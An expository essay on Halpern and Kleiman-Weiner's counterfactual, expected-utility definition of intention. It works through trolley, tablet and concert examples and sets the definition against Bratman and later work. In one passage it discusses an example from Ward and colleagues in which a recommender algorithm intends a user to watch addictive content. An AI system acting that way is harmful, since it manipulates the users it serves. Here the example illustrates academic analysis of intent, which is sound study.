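# The Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner definition of intention: counterfactuals, expected utility and blame

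## What the definition is for and the causal models behind it

The Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner definition of intention is a formal test of whether an agent who performs an action intends a given outcome of it. Roughly, the agent intends the outcome if he would not have performed the action had it made no difference to whether the outcome occurred. The definition uses a causal model to determine what would have happened under other choices, and expected utility, the average value of an action's possible results weighted by their probability, to determine what the agent would have chosen.

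The usual test case is the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is heading for five people who cannot get out of its way. A bystander cannot stop it, but he can pull a lever that diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one man. He pulls the lever, and the five live and the man dies. Did the bystander intend the man's death, or did he only foresee it?

Foresight alone cannot show which outcome the bystander intended, because he was as sure that the one man would die as he was that the five would be saved. In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) instead consider what he would have done if the facts had been different. He would still have pulled the lever if doing so had made no difference to the man, but not if it had made no difference to the five. So he intended to save the five, and the man's death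 was a side effect.

Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist at Cornell University, and Max Kleiman-Weiner, then at MIT's department of brain and cognitive sciences, published the conference version of their paper at AAAI-18, an artificial intelligence conference held in New Orleans in February 2018. The full version followed in October, with more examples and some changes to the definitions. Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2015) had already used the central idea in *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making*, where they identified intended outcomes by asking which of them the agent's choice depended on. They used influence diagrams, a kind of decision graph, while the 2018 paper uses causal models.

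The change of framework was meant to bring together the three notions on which Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner take judgments of moral responsibility to rest: causation, blameworthiness and intention. Halpern had already worked out a theory of causation with Judea Pearl in terms of causal models, and the 2018 paper defines blameworthiness and intention in the same terms. Part of the motive was practical, since autonomous vehicles and other artificial agents will need some way of evaluating responsibility and cannot apply a notion that nobody has defined. Halpern called the work "preliminary steps" in the abstract of a talk for the University of Toronto's *Perspectives on Ethics* series.

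### The trolley case as a causal model

A causal model is a set of variables with equations that relate them. Factors outside the model determine the values of the *exogenous* variables, and the equations determine the values of the others. The others include the action variable, A, whose possible values are the actions open to the agent.

For the trolley, let A = 1 if the bystander pulls the lever and A = 0 if he does not. Let O₁ = 1 if the five people die and O₂ = 1 if the man on the side track dies, with 0 meaning survival in each case. Two equations cover the outcomes:

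- O₁ = 1 − A (the five die if he leaves the lever alone)
- O₂ = A (the man dies if he pulls it)

An exogenous variable represents the factors outside the model that determine whether the bystander pulls the lever. A *context* gives every exogenous variable a value, and a causal model together with a context is a *causal setting*. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner allow only models without loops of influence, so the variables can be put in an order where each depends only on earlier ones. Solving the equations in that order gives a unique assignment of values to all the variables, which they call a *world*. In the context where the bystander pulls the lever, the world is A = 1, O₁ = 0, O₂ = 1.

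Such a model is useful for counterfactuals because one can intervene on it. *Fixing a variable* means replacing its equation with a chosen value and leaving every other equation unchanged. In the context where the bystander in fact pulls the lever, fixing A at 0 represents "if he hadn't pulled it", and the remaining equations give the world in which the five die and the man lives.

An intervention can fix outcomes as well as actions, though fixing outcomes is less familiar. Fixing A at 0 and O₂ at 1 gives a world in which the bystander leaves the lever alone, the five die, and the man on the side track dies too, although no trolley comes near him. The model need not include a cause for his death, because the intervention overrides the equation for O₂. The test for intended outcomes depends on such worlds, even though they look contrived. To find out whether the bystander intended the man's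 death, one has to ask what the bystander would have had reason to do if that death were already settled.

Fixing a variable affects other variables only if they depend on it. Suppose we add to the paper's basic trolley model a variable T for the track the trolley takes, with T = A, O₁ = 1 − T and O₂ = T. Fixing T at 0 (the main track) while A = 1 kills the five, as if the points had jammed. Fixing O₂ at 0 while A = 1 spares the man but does not send the trolley back to the main track, so the five are still safe.

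Real agents are rarely certain what their actions will cause, so Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give the agent an *epistemic state*, which consists of a probability distribution over causal settings and a utility function on worlds. The distribution represents what the agent believes before he acts. It covers uncertainty about both the equations and the context, since causal settings can differ in either. Utility is assigned to whole worlds, so in general the man's death has no utility by itself, although many examples add up a value for each event for convenience. The utility function represents the agent's own preferences, even if they are immoral.

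Write s for a causal setting and w(s, A←a) for the world that results when one fixes the action variable at a in that setting. The expected utility of an action is then

$$EU(a) = \sum_{s} \Pr(s)\, u\big(w(s, A \leftarrow a)\big).$$

To illustrate with numbers that are not in the paper, suppose the bystander thinks there is a 0.9 chance that the lever works and a 0.1 chance that it has rusted solid, in which case the five die whatever he does. He counts each death as −1. Pulling the lever has expected utility 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × (−5) = −1.4. Leaving it alone has expected utility −5, because the five then die whether or not the lever works. The formula fixes A by intervention, so it scores every available action in the same way, regardless of what the context would have led him to do.

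### Whether the agent intended the action

We can ask whether the bystander intended to pull the lever or stumbled against it, and whether he intended the man on the side track to die. Suppose a second bystander cares nothing for the five but has hated that man for years, and he pulls the lever just as deliberately. Both bystanders intended to pull the lever, but only the second intended the man to die.

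Ordinary language distinguishes, if untidily, between intending an action and intending an outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that one can always recast "I intend that p" as an intention to do something, namely to bring it about that p, whereas "I intend to walk home" is hard to recast as an intention that something be the case. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner word their definitions to match this distinction. An agent intends an action, and intends *to bring about* an outcome *by* doing that action.

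Definition 4.1 in the paper deals with the action. Relative to an epistemic state, an agent intended action a in a causal setting if and only if three conditions hold:

1. He performed a in that setting.
2. a was not the only action available, so A has at least two possible values.
3. EU(a) ≥ EU(a′) for every available action a′.

The bystander with the rusty lever passes because pulling it has an expected utility of −1.4, against −5 for leaving it alone. The hater also passes. If he gets a utility of 1 for the man's death and 0 otherwise, pulling the lever has an expected utility of 0.9, against 0 for leaving it alone.

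The definition is backward-looking, as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say, because condition 1 requires that the agent actually performed the action. They contrast it with intending to bring about an outcome by an action, which they treat as forward-looking. Condition 3 uses "at least as high" rather than "higher", so an agent who picks one of two equally good actions still intended the one he picked.

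Condition 2 rules out cases like an epileptic seizure. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner observe that nobody would call a seizure intended, since the person could not have done otherwise. Condition 3 excludes only the seizures that people would prefer not to have. A patient whose doctors need to record a seizure may be hoping for one, and if it comes, it is the outcome he most prefers. It doesn't count as intended only because he had no alternative.

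Whether a cashier who opens a safe at gunpoint intends to open it depends on which actions the model includes. If the model includes only opening the safe, on the grounds that the cashier had no real choice, he did not intend to open it. If it also includes refusing and probably being shot, he did intend to open it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner allow either model. The second seems to me to describe most robberies more naturally, because the cashier knows what he is doing and why, and the threat is a reason not to blame him for it.

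The second describes most robberies more naturally, because the cashier knows what he is doing and why, and the threat is better treated as a reason not to blame him.

The full version adds two harder cases from philosophy. The first is Donald Davidson's climber, who is holding a rope tied to his companion. The companion has lost his footing and is hanging from the rope, and the climber knows that he can save himself by letting go. The thought upsets him so much that he loses his grip. He let go by accident, even though letting go was what he had most reason to do if only his own survival counted.

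Conditions 1 and 3 both hold, so the result depends on condition 2. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner argue that the climber had no alternative left at the moment the rope slipped, and so did not intend to let go. Had he stayed calm and released the rope at that same moment, he would have had other options, and the act would have been intended. This gives the right answer, but it is hard to see how anyone could build the model without already knowing that answer. The two climbers look alike from the outside. We know that one of them had a single option because his hand opened without his deciding to open it, and that is close to what the definition was supposed to establish.

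The other case comes from Roderick Chisholm. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. The plan agitates Louis so badly that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis thought it extremely unlikely that the pedestrian was his uncle, and he would have preferred not to run over a stranger, so under condition 3 he did not intend to run the man over. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner conclude that he did not intend his uncle's death by that act either.

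Whether condition 3 holds depends on how likely Louis thought it was that the pedestrian was his uncle. Suppose, for illustration, that missing the pedestrian has utility 0, killing his uncle 100 and killing a stranger −50, and that Louis gives probability p to the pedestrian's being his uncle. Running him over then has expected utility 100p − 50(1 − p), or 150p − 50. This is negative whenever p is below one third, and at one in a thousand it is −49.85. But if Louis recognised his uncle a second before the car began to slide, p is close to 1 and condition 3 holds. The killing is still an accident, but the definition gives that result only if we say that a driver who has lost control has no alternatives, which brings back the difficulty with the climber.

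Condition 3 can also exclude acts that are not accidents. A man who believes that another drink is the worse choice, and pours it anyway, does not pour it by accident, but under Definition 4.1 he does not intend to pour it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner assume that agents maximise expected utility, which rules this case out because a man who pours the drink must prefer it. But the same reasoning applies to Louis. If whatever people do reveals what they prefer, condition 3 always holds and cannot pick out accidents. The utilities have to come from evidence other than the act.

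### Intention as commitment to a plan

A different tradition starts from intentions about the future. Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, observes that people decide in advance what they will do, which helps them coordinate their later actions with one another and with other people's. On his view, an intention is typically part of such a plan, and is a distinct state of mind that cannot be reduced to desires and beliefs. Bratman (1987) expanded this idea into a book-length planning theory, in which plans are partial and guide further reasoning about how to fill them in.

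By Bratman's classification, the 2018 definition reduces intentions to beliefs and desires. An epistemic state contains only probabilities and utilities, which are a formal version of beliefs and desires, and the definition computes intentions from these. It also starts from the action performed, whereas Bratman thinks one should start from future-directed intentions.

Bratman's best-known argument shows why the starting point matters. An ambidextrous player plays two video games at once, each with a target that is hard to hit. He knows that the games are linked so that he cannot hit both targets, but hitting either earns a reward, and trying for both improves his chances. He hits target 1, through skill and in the way he was trying to. Surely he hit it intentionally. If that required an intention to hit target 1, then by symmetry he must also have intended to hit target 2, and he would have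 had two intentions that he knew could not both succeed. That would be irrational, yet his strategy was sensible. Bratman concludes that a person can do something intentionally without having intended to do that particular thing, as long as they intended something.

Definition 4.1 uses "intended" for the first of these notions, doing something intentionally. Under it, the player's choice to play both games is straightforwardly intended, because that choice had the highest expected utility. The definition has no counterpart to the consistency requirement that Bratman's argument depends on. Bratman notes that someone can rationally want both to play basketball and to finish a paper today while knowing there is time for only one, but cannot rationally intend both. The issue never arises in a single choice between complete actions, because the agent takes only one.

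Computer scientists took up the planning view early. Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is Choice with Commitment*, built a logic in which an intention is a goal that the agent will drop only under stated conditions, and they used it to analyse the roles that Bratman gives to intentions. Rao and Georgeff, in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, went further by treating intention as equal in status to belief and desire and not reducible to either. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner point out that Cohen and Levesque's logic has no utilities and cannot express counterfactuals. It also needs an extra clause, about what the agent intended before carrying out the plan, to handle cases like Louis and his uncle. They think Cohen and Levesque's account is so complicated partly because it deals with plans over time.

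That is a fair point, but the 2018 account is also limited in how it deals with time. Suppose two routes home are equally good and someone settles on the northern one. For Bratman, this changes his state of mind, because he now has a plan and can arrange to meet a friend along the way. But his probabilities and utilities may not have changed, and if so, his intentions under Definition 4.1 don't change until he sets off. The same problem arises with Louis on the road. If we model his drive to the house as an action, the outcomes he intends by it include his uncle's death. But the model can't distinguish a Louis who has made up his mind from one who will decide again at the door.

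Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues had a broader aim in 2015, which was to capture five features of intention from Bratman, including that intentions are directed at the future and form partial plans. They devised a trolley case to show why this matters. One person is on the main track and five are on the side track, but a second switch on the side track can divert the trolley onto an empty third track. An agent throws the first switch, sending the trolley towards the five. This makes sense only if she also intends to throw the second switch, so that nobody dies.

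Definition 4.1 gives the wrong verdict on this case if A stands for the first switch alone and the second stays where it is. Assume each death counts as −1 and the effort of throwing a switch counts as nothing. Throwing the first switch is then worth −5 and leaving it is worth −1, so the definition classes the throw as unintended, even though the agent did it deliberately. Adding an equation on which she throws the second switch when the trolley arrives corrects the verdict, because the comparison becomes 0 against −1. But her own next decision is then a fact in the model for her to predict, like the speed of the trolley.

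Alternatively, A can range over whole strategies: throw both switches, throw only the first, or throw neither. These score 0, −5 and −1, so throwing both scores highest. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner write in a footnote that this added generality "has no impact on the framework". That is true of the formulas, but condition 1 is harder to apply. Between the two switches the agent has not yet performed the strategy, which is when an onlooker would most like to know what she intends. If performing a strategy only means having adopted it, then the model again relies on the commitment that Bratman, Cohen and Levesque tried to explain, without explaining it.

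## When an agent intends to affect something: the expected-utility test

If the five had been going to live anyway, the bystander would have had no reason to pull the lever, so he pulled it to save them. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the same idea with Alice, who waters her plants to make them grow, because she would not want to water them if they were sure to grow anyway. Definition 4.4 in the full version of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's paper turns this idea into a comparison of expected utilities, which identifies the variables that an agent *intends to affect*, such as whether the five die. A separate definition identifies the value the agent wants a variable to have, which in the trolley case is that the five live.

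### Definition 4.4

The test compares the chosen action, a, with the alternatives in a *reference set*, REF(a). For the bystander who pulls the lever, the only alternative is leaving it alone. In a causal setting s, doing a gives every variable some value. For a set of variables Z, write z_s(a) for the values that a gives them in s. Then

$$G(a', Z) = \sum_{s} \Pr(s)\, u\big(w(s, A \leftarrow a', Z \leftarrow z_s(a))\big)$$

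is the expected utility of an alternative a′ with a's effects on Z thrown in. Call this *granting* those effects to a′. (Neither the letter G nor the word is the paper's; Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner write the sums out in full.)

An agent intends to affect the variables in O by doing a, given an epistemic state and a reference set, if and only if there is a set O′ containing all of O that meets two conditions:

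(a) Some alternative becomes at least as good as a once it has a's effects on O′:

$$EU(a) \le \max_{a' \in REF(a)} G(a', O')$$

(b) For every strict subset O* of O′, a is still better than all the alternatives:

$$EU(a) > \max_{a' \in REF(a)} G(a', O^*)$$

An O′ that meets both conditions is a *minimal set*. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe it as the smallest set of outcomes that the agent is trying to affect. Once those variables have the values he wants, he has no further motivation to do *a*. He intends to affect every variable in such a set. O′ can be larger than O because someone with two aims may still act to achieve one when the other is guaranteed.

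### The trolley worked through

The paper gives its verdict on the basic trolley case without figures, so the numbers here are only illustrative. Each death counts as −1 and the effort of pulling the lever as −0.1, and the bystander is certain that the lever works. Pulling it is therefore worth −1.1, and leaving it is worth −5. As before, O₁ stands for whether the five die and O₂ for whether the man dies. The table shows what leaving the lever would be worth if it had various effects of pulling it.

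| Effects granted | What happens if he leaves the lever | Utility | At least −1.1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | the five die, the man lives | −5 | no |
| O₁ | everyone lives | 0 | yes |
| O₂ | all six die | −6 | no |
| O₁ and O₂ | the five live, the man dies | −1 | yes |

Leaving the lever alone becomes the better choice if the survival of the five is granted, but not if nothing is granted, so {O₁} is a minimal set. Granting only the man's death does not make leaving the lever the better choice. Granting both outcomes does, but that pair is not minimal because O₁ is enough on its own. The bystander therefore intends to affect whether the five die, but not whether the man does.

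The test gives the opposite result for the second bystander, who hates the man. With his earlier utilities (1 for the man's death and 0 otherwise) and the same −0.1 for effort, pulling the lever is worth 0.9 and leaving it is worth 0. If the five would survive anyway, leaving it is still worth 0, but if the man would die anyway, leaving it is worth 1. His only minimal set is therefore {O₂}. Both men face the same causal model and take the same action, so the difference comes entirely from their utilities.

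### Fixing effects one causal setting at a time

When the agent is uncertain, one fixes O′ separately in each causal setting, at the value a would have given it in that setting. Suppose the lever has a 0.1 chance of having rusted solid. Counting the effort, pulling it is worth −1.5. If the agent leaves the lever but we grant the effect pulling would have had on the five, they are saved only in the setting where the lever is not rusted. Leaving it is then worth 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−5) = −0.5, which is still higher than −1.5, so the verdict does not change.

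In other cases, making the outcome certain would change the verdict. Suppose a woman goes for a walk on a day with an even chance of sunshine. The walk is worth 1 to her, and sunshine is worth 5 whether she is indoors or out, so the expected utility is 3.5 for walking and 2.5 for staying in. If "granting the sunshine" meant making it certain, staying in would be worth 5, and she would count as having walked in order to affect the weather. Fixing the sunshine setting by setting leaves the sun out in exactly the settings where it was already out, so staying in is still worth 2.5 and the absurd result disappears. A variable that the action cannot influence is never in a minimal set, because fixing it changes nothing.

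The maximum in the formula is outside the sum, so the agent has to choose a single alternative for all the settings. He cannot choose the best alternative for each setting because he does not know which setting he is in.

### Minimality and the empty set

Clause (b) covers every strict subset of O′, not just those with one variable fewer. Granting an unwelcome effect makes an alternative worse, so a larger set can do worse than a smaller one. In the table, adding the man's death to the survival of the five lowers the figure from 0 to −1. So even if all the subsets with one variable fewer fail, a smaller one may still pass.

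*Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (Ashton, 2021) restates the definition but considers only the subsets of O′ that contain O. To test whether the bystander intends to affect the man's death, let O be {O₂} and let O′ be the pair {O₁, O₂}. The pair passes clause (a), at −1 against −1.1. The only smaller set that contains O₂ is {O₂}, which fails clause (a), so on Ashton's wording the bystander would intend to affect the man's death. The original definition avoids this result because it also considers {O₁}, which passes.

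The change would also reverse the result of Ashton's own main example. A plane owner blows up his aircraft in flight to collect the insurance, knowing that the passengers will die. The payout is worth 100 to him, an afternoon's shopping instead of planting the bomb is worth 1, and the deaths are worth some negative amount k. Ashton concludes that the owner did not directly intend the deaths. But if the payout and the deaths are both granted, shopping is worth 101 + k and the bomb 100 + k. If only the deaths are granted, shopping is worth 1 + k and the bomb is still worth 100 + k. By the restated clause, he therefore intends to affect the deaths as well as the payout. Ashton's conclusion is correct under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's clause, because the payout passes the test alone.

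The smallest subset of all is the empty one. Granting no effects leaves each alternative with its ordinary expected utility, so for the empty set clause (b) becomes

$$EU(a) > EU(a') \quad \text{for every } a' \in REF(a).$$

This requirement is easy to overlook because the formula doesn't state it separately, but without it the test would produce nonsense. Suppose a traveller takes a slow bus, worth −2 to him, when a train worth −1 was available at the same fare. The bus has no effect on the station clock, so giving the train the same effect on the clock leaves its value at −1. That is at least as good as −2, so the clock passes clause (a). Only the requirement about the empty set prevents the conclusion that he took the bus to affect the clock.

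Together with clause (a), the empty-set case of clause (b) also implies a condition that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner mention before Definition 4.4 but seem to leave out of it. The condition is that the agent should prefer a's effects on the variables in O to those of a′. Let a′ be the alternative that does best once it is given a's effects on O′. By clause (a), a′ is then at least as good as a. By the empty-set case of clause (b), a′ with its own effects is worse than a. So the agent prefers a′ with a's effects on O′ to a′ with its own.

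### Granting an effect and removing it

In the informal summary of the definition, we suppose that the action makes no difference to the outcome. This could mean that the outcome happens whether or not the agent acts, or that it doesn't happen in either case.

In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, a man plants a bomb to kill his cousin. They suggest two reasons why the bomb might make no difference: the cousin is about to die of a heart attack, or he is wearing a bomb-proof vest. The cousin dies with or without the bomb in the first case, and survives the bombing in the second. Definition 4.4 formalises only the first case. Yet when Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner explain the trolley verdict in words, they suppose, as in the vest case, that the action doesn't lead to the death. They say the bystander would have pulled the lever even if the man on the track had not died.

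In the trolley case, granting an effect to the alternative gives the same result as removing it from the chosen action. Pulling the lever is originally better than leaving it by 3.9. If the five would also survive when he leaves the lever, the utility of leaving it rises by 5. If they would die even when he pulls it, the utility of pulling falls by 5. Either change makes pulling worse than leaving the lever by 1.1. Applying either method to the man's death instead makes pulling better by 4.9. The two methods agree whenever each effect has a fixed utility of its own, no effect influences another, and there is only one alternative, because both then shift the gap between the two actions by the same amount.

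The two differ when the value of one effect depends on another. Suppose the expense and trouble of taking a tablet reduce a patient's utility by 3. The tablet contains an antibiotic that is certain to cure his infection, and the cure is worth 10 to him. It also contains a painkiller whose relief is worth 4, but only if the infection persists. Taking the tablet is worth 7, since the painkiller adds nothing once he is cured, and not taking it is worth 0.

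| Effect granted or removed | Not taking the tablet, with the effect granted (compare 7) | Taking the tablet, with the effect removed (compare 0) |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 7 |
| cure | 10 | 1 |
| painkiller | 4 | 7 |
| both | 10 | −3 |

If he could have the cure without the tablet, he would not take the tablet. If he could have only the painkiller without the tablet, he would still take the tablet. Granting therefore gives {cure} as the sole minimal set. Under removal, he would still take the tablet for the pain if the cure were taken away, and he would also take it if only the painkiller were taken away. He stops only when both are gone, so the minimal set is {cure, painkiller}, and the pain relief counts as something he intends to affect. The informal summary does worse if it is read as removal and applied to one effect at a time. It implies that he intended neither effect, because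 he would have taken the tablet if only the cure were missing or only the painkiller were missing.

Granting seems to give the better answer. The patient takes the tablet for the cure, which he is certain it will bring. The painkiller would be a reason to take it if the antibiotic failed, but he is sure that it will work. If he is less sure, the painkiller begins to matter. With probability p of a cure, taking the tablet is worth 10p + 4(1 − p) − 3, or 1 + 6p. Granting the painkiller's effect alone makes not taking the tablet worth 4, which is at least as much as taking it when p is one half or less. At p = 0.4, taking the tablet is worth 3.4, and granting either effect alone makes not taking it worth 4, so he intends to affect both.

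Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues used the removal test in their 2015 paper. They deleted outcome nodes from the influence diagram and recomputed the agent's best policy. If the policy changed, and deleting fewer nodes would not have changed it, the agent intended those outcomes. They added that other aspects of intention might require altering the utilities instead. The 2018 paper describes this earlier account as one of "fixation", in which fixing a minimal set of nodes makes some other action at least as good. That description fits the granting test rather than the 2015 definition. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner add that the two accounts give the same results in the standard examples, as one would expect, because most of those examples calculate utility by adding up lives.

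Ashton points out that deleting a node is ambiguous. If one deletes the cure from the patient's diagram, it is unclear whether the painkiller still has its value. Ashton's modified version avoids this problem by keeping the node but barring it from taking the value the agent foresaw, whatever the agent does. But Ashton applies this to one node at a time, so for the tablet he would get the same answer as the informal summary, that neither effect counts as intended.

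### Utilities for worlds that cannot happen

Ashton objects, however, that granting requires the agent to have utilities for combinations of events that the agent's own beliefs rule out. He asks whether the plane owner should get the utility of an insurance payout in a world where the insurer has paid but nothing has exploded, and if so, whether the utility function contains hidden causal information. He thinks the 2018 definition demands more of the utility function in this respect than the 2015 one.

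Removing an outcome also requires assigning utilities to strange worlds, such as one where the trolley turns onto the side track and the five die anyway. And most of the questions raised by granting an outcome are easy to answer. Asked whether he would be content to have the insurance money without the explosion, a plane owner who wanted only the money would obviously say yes, which shows that he was after the money and not the explosion.

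The test is harder to apply when the value of a result depends on how it came about. Suppose a mountaineer values reaching the summit on foot at 10, the effort of climbing at −3, and being set down there by helicopter at 2. Climbing is worth 7 to him. If he stayed at home but was granted presence on the summit, he would get only 2, so he would still prefer to climb. The set {presence on the summit} therefore fails the test, although he surely climbed in order to get to the top. The model needs another variable, such as the achievement of having climbed the mountain, before any set passes. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner make a similar addition elsewhere, with a variable for the sense of accomplishment that a student gets from good grades. This works, but the modeler has to notice that the variable is missing.

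### The two versions of the inequality

The conference version of the definition differs from the full one in a detail that looks minor. In clause (a) it has "<" where the full version has "≤", and in clause (b) it has "≥" where the full version has ">". So in the conference version an alternative has to become strictly better than a, and in the full version it only has to become as good. (The conference text also has a misprint. Clause (b) repeats O′ where Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner evidently mean O*, and on a literal reading it contradicts clause (a), so that nobody could ever intend to affect anything.)

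The two versions agree on the trolley because no value in the table is exactly −1.1. They disagree about simple acts that have no drawback. Suppose someone presses a button, with negligible effort, to turn on a light that is worth 10 to her. Pressing is worth 10 and not pressing is worth 0. If the light were going to come on anyway, not pressing would also be worth 10, which is equal to pressing but no better. The full version concludes that she intends to affect the light, but the conference version concludes that she intends to affect nothing, which is plainly wrong.

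The weak inequality in the full version has a more general advantage. Suppose that a is strictly better than every alternative in the reference set and that the agent cares only about what comes of his action, so that his utility doesn't depend directly on the action variable. If an alternative is given all of a's effects, the resulting world differs from the one a produces only in the action itself, so it has the same utility and clause (a) holds. The clause fails for the empty set, because a is strictly better when the alternative is given none of its effects. Some nonempty minimal set of variables must therefore satisfy the clause. So in the full version, an agent who strictly preferred what he did intended to affect something, unless he valued the act in itself. If a man sings in the bath because he likes singing, giving silence all the effects of singing won't make it as good, and it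 seems right that he isn't singing in order to affect anything.

A small utility penalty for acting would make the conference version work in the button case. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues had built such a penalty into their 2015 model, where any policy that departs from the default loses a little utility. If the penalty is 0.1, pressing is worth 9.9, and not pressing with the light on is strictly better. The penalty doesn't help when a person deliberately sticks to the default. Suppose a man keeps a secret, worth 10 to him, by saying nothing, and the effort of speaking would lower his utility by 0.1. If the secret stayed safe even when he spoke, speaking would have a utility of 9.9, against 10 for silence. If he were also spared the effort, speaking would have a utility of exactly 10. That is never strictly better, so by the conference version he keeps quiet without intending to affect the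 secret. By the full version he does intend to affect it, though the minimal set also includes the tiny effort he saved, which is slightly absurd.

Allowing equality forced a second change. In the conference version, the reference set may contain the chosen action itself. This is harmless there, because a with its own effects is exactly as good as a, not better. In the full version, it would break the definition, because comparing a with itself would let the empty set pass clause (a) every time, and there would be no other minimal sets. The full version therefore requires that REF(a) not include a.

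Later work follows the full version in allowing equality. Ashton cites the conference paper, as do Ward and colleagues, but both restate the definition with "≤". *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023), by Hammond, Fox and colleagues, adapts the test to models with several agents and also requires only that another decision become at least as good. These models include each agent's payoff as a variable, so the test must allow equality. In one example a robot patrols, and the minimal set of variables it is trying to affect contains only its own payoff. Fixing that payoff at what patrolling would bring makes not patrolling exactly as good as patrolling.

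The formula also differs from ordinary speech when another action is exactly as good as a. It doesn't follow that the agent *would not have done* a, since he might have done either. Ward and colleagues encounter this problem when they compare their own utility-based definition, which builds on Definition 4.4, with one based only on whether an agent's behaviour changes when an outcome is guaranteed. They prove that the two definitions coincide for an agent that behaves optimally under every intervention, but they have to assume that the agent gives up the alternative policy only for a strictly higher utility. Under that assumption, an agent who no longer gains anything by doing a goes back to the alternative, so it is accurate to say that he would not have done a.

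### Ties and weakness of will

The full version has a drawback when some alternative in the reference set is already as good as a. The empty set then satisfies clause (a), and every other set fails clause (b) because the empty set is a strict subset of it. The definition therefore implies that the agent intended to affect nothing.

A woman with a free evening can go to a concert, where the music is worth 5 to her and the ticket costs 1, or have dinner with a friend, which is worth 4. She goes to the concert. If the reference set contains only the dinner, both options are worth 4, and by the full version she did not intend to affect whether she heard the music. The conference version gets this right, because its test for the empty set requires only that the dinner not be strictly better. Adding the music to the dinner raises the dinner's value to 9, against 4 for the concert, so the music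 counts. The full version also gets the case right if the reference set instead contains an evening at home worth 0, because home with the music is worth 5. Choosing a different reference set can therefore often avoid the problem.

An example from Ward and colleagues shows how easily two policies can tie. Their definition also uses the weak inequality and requires minimality. A recommender algorithm gets a utility of 1 if a user watches what it shows her. She watches anything that matches her taste, which is for comedy or drama with equal probability, and she also watches addictive content. The algorithm can infer her taste, so it has two optimal policies, matching her taste or showing her addictive content. Ward and colleagues conclude that if it shows her addictive content, it intends her to watch, because any other policy would be just as good if she were guaranteed to watch. But matching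 her taste is just as good even without that guarantee. If that is the only policy in the reference set, the empty set satisfies the condition, so by minimality the algorithm doesn't intend her to watch. The conclusion holds only if the reference set includes a worse policy, such as always showing comedy, which has an expected utility of 0.5.

Using the weak inequality in both clauses does not combine the advantages of the two versions. If the concert and the dinner both have expected utility 4, granting the dinner an irrelevant variable, such as the weather, leaves it at 4. Both clauses would then be satisfied, and the definition would imply that she went to the concert in order to affect the weather. Clause (b) has to be the exact negation of clause (a), so equality can satisfy only one of them. Counting equality in favour of an intention gives the wrong result for ties, and counting it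 against gives the wrong result for acts without costs.

The man who pours another drink against his own judgment, and so fails Definition 4.1, is a problem for this test too. Suppose the pleasure is worth 3 and the hangover −5, so that pouring is worth −2 and not pouring is worth 0. Under both versions, he intends no effect, because not pouring is already strictly better. But he did pour the drink for the pleasure, and this seems as clear as it would be if he faced no hangover.

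The drinker breaks Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's assumption that agents maximise expected utility. If he pours for an expected utility of −2 when he could have had 0, then comparing expected utilities does not show what he would have done in other circumstances either. To that extent, the fault lies in the assumption rather than in the definition. Ashton calls the assumption a strong one because people may have limited rationality.

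Ties are different, because expected utility theory allows a perfect maximiser who faces two equally good options to choose one of them for a reason. A tie is enough to satisfy Definition 4.1, so in the full version the woman intended to go to the concert but, compared with the dinner, did not intend to affect anything by going. The conference version has no such mismatch, because its clause (b), applied to the empty set, is the same condition as in Definition 4.1, limited to the reference set. The result for ties is therefore a fault of the full version, though a small one, since exact ties are rare outside simple models.

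Even in the drinker's case, the assumption does not fully excuse the formula, which gives "not intended" when the most one could justify is that the test does not apply. With the same figures, the formula would also imply that a man who hits his brother in a rage, for the satisfaction of hurting him and against his own better judgment, did not intend to hurt him. Anyone who uses the definition should first check whether the agent did what he himself judged best, and draw no conclusion if he did not.

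Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest trying other decision rules, such as maximin, which chooses the action with the least bad worst case. That would help with people who reason differently about risk, but not with weakness of will, because a weak-willed person fails to follow his own rule, whatever it is. The behavioural definition of Ward and colleagues looks more promising because it does not use utilities. If the drinker would leave the bottle alone when he could get the same pleasure from something already in front of him, then he was pouring for the pleasure, whether or not pouring was his best option. This test returns to the counterfactual question behind the whole approach, but someone has to find out how he would actually behave rather than calculate it from expected utility.

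## Side effects and means

In the basic trolley case, the man's death belongs to no minimal set, whatever figures are chosen. Under fairly mild conditions, the same is true of any effect that the agent would rather avoid and that leads to nothing he wants. This follows from Definition 4.4 in a few lines, though Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner do not state it as a theorem.

### Why unwelcome side effects drop out

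Suppose there is a single alternative, a′, and that utilities are additive, meaning that the utility of a world is a sum of separate amounts, one for each variable. Let X be an effect of a that meets two conditions:

- No other variable that the agent cares about depends on X.
- The value a gives X is never better for him than the value X would take if we did not fix it.

Take any set O′ that contains X and passes clause (a). Now stop fixing X and keep the rest fixed. Nothing else that matters to the agent changes, and X itself either stays the same or improves. Therefore

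$$G(a', O' \setminus \{X\}) \ge G(a', O') \ge EU(a).$$

The smaller set also satisfies clause (a), so O′ is not minimal and fails clause (b). The same argument applies to effects the agent is indifferent to, and it also works for the conference version.

The size of a harm does not affect whether the agent intends it, as long as the agent still acts. Suppose the man on the side track is the bystander's brother, whose death he counts as −3.5, with −0.1 for the effort of pulling the lever. Pulling is then worth −3.6 and leaving the lever is worth −5. If his brother were going to die anyway, leaving it would be worth −8.5, so he would have even more reason to pull it. He therefore does not intend his brother's death.

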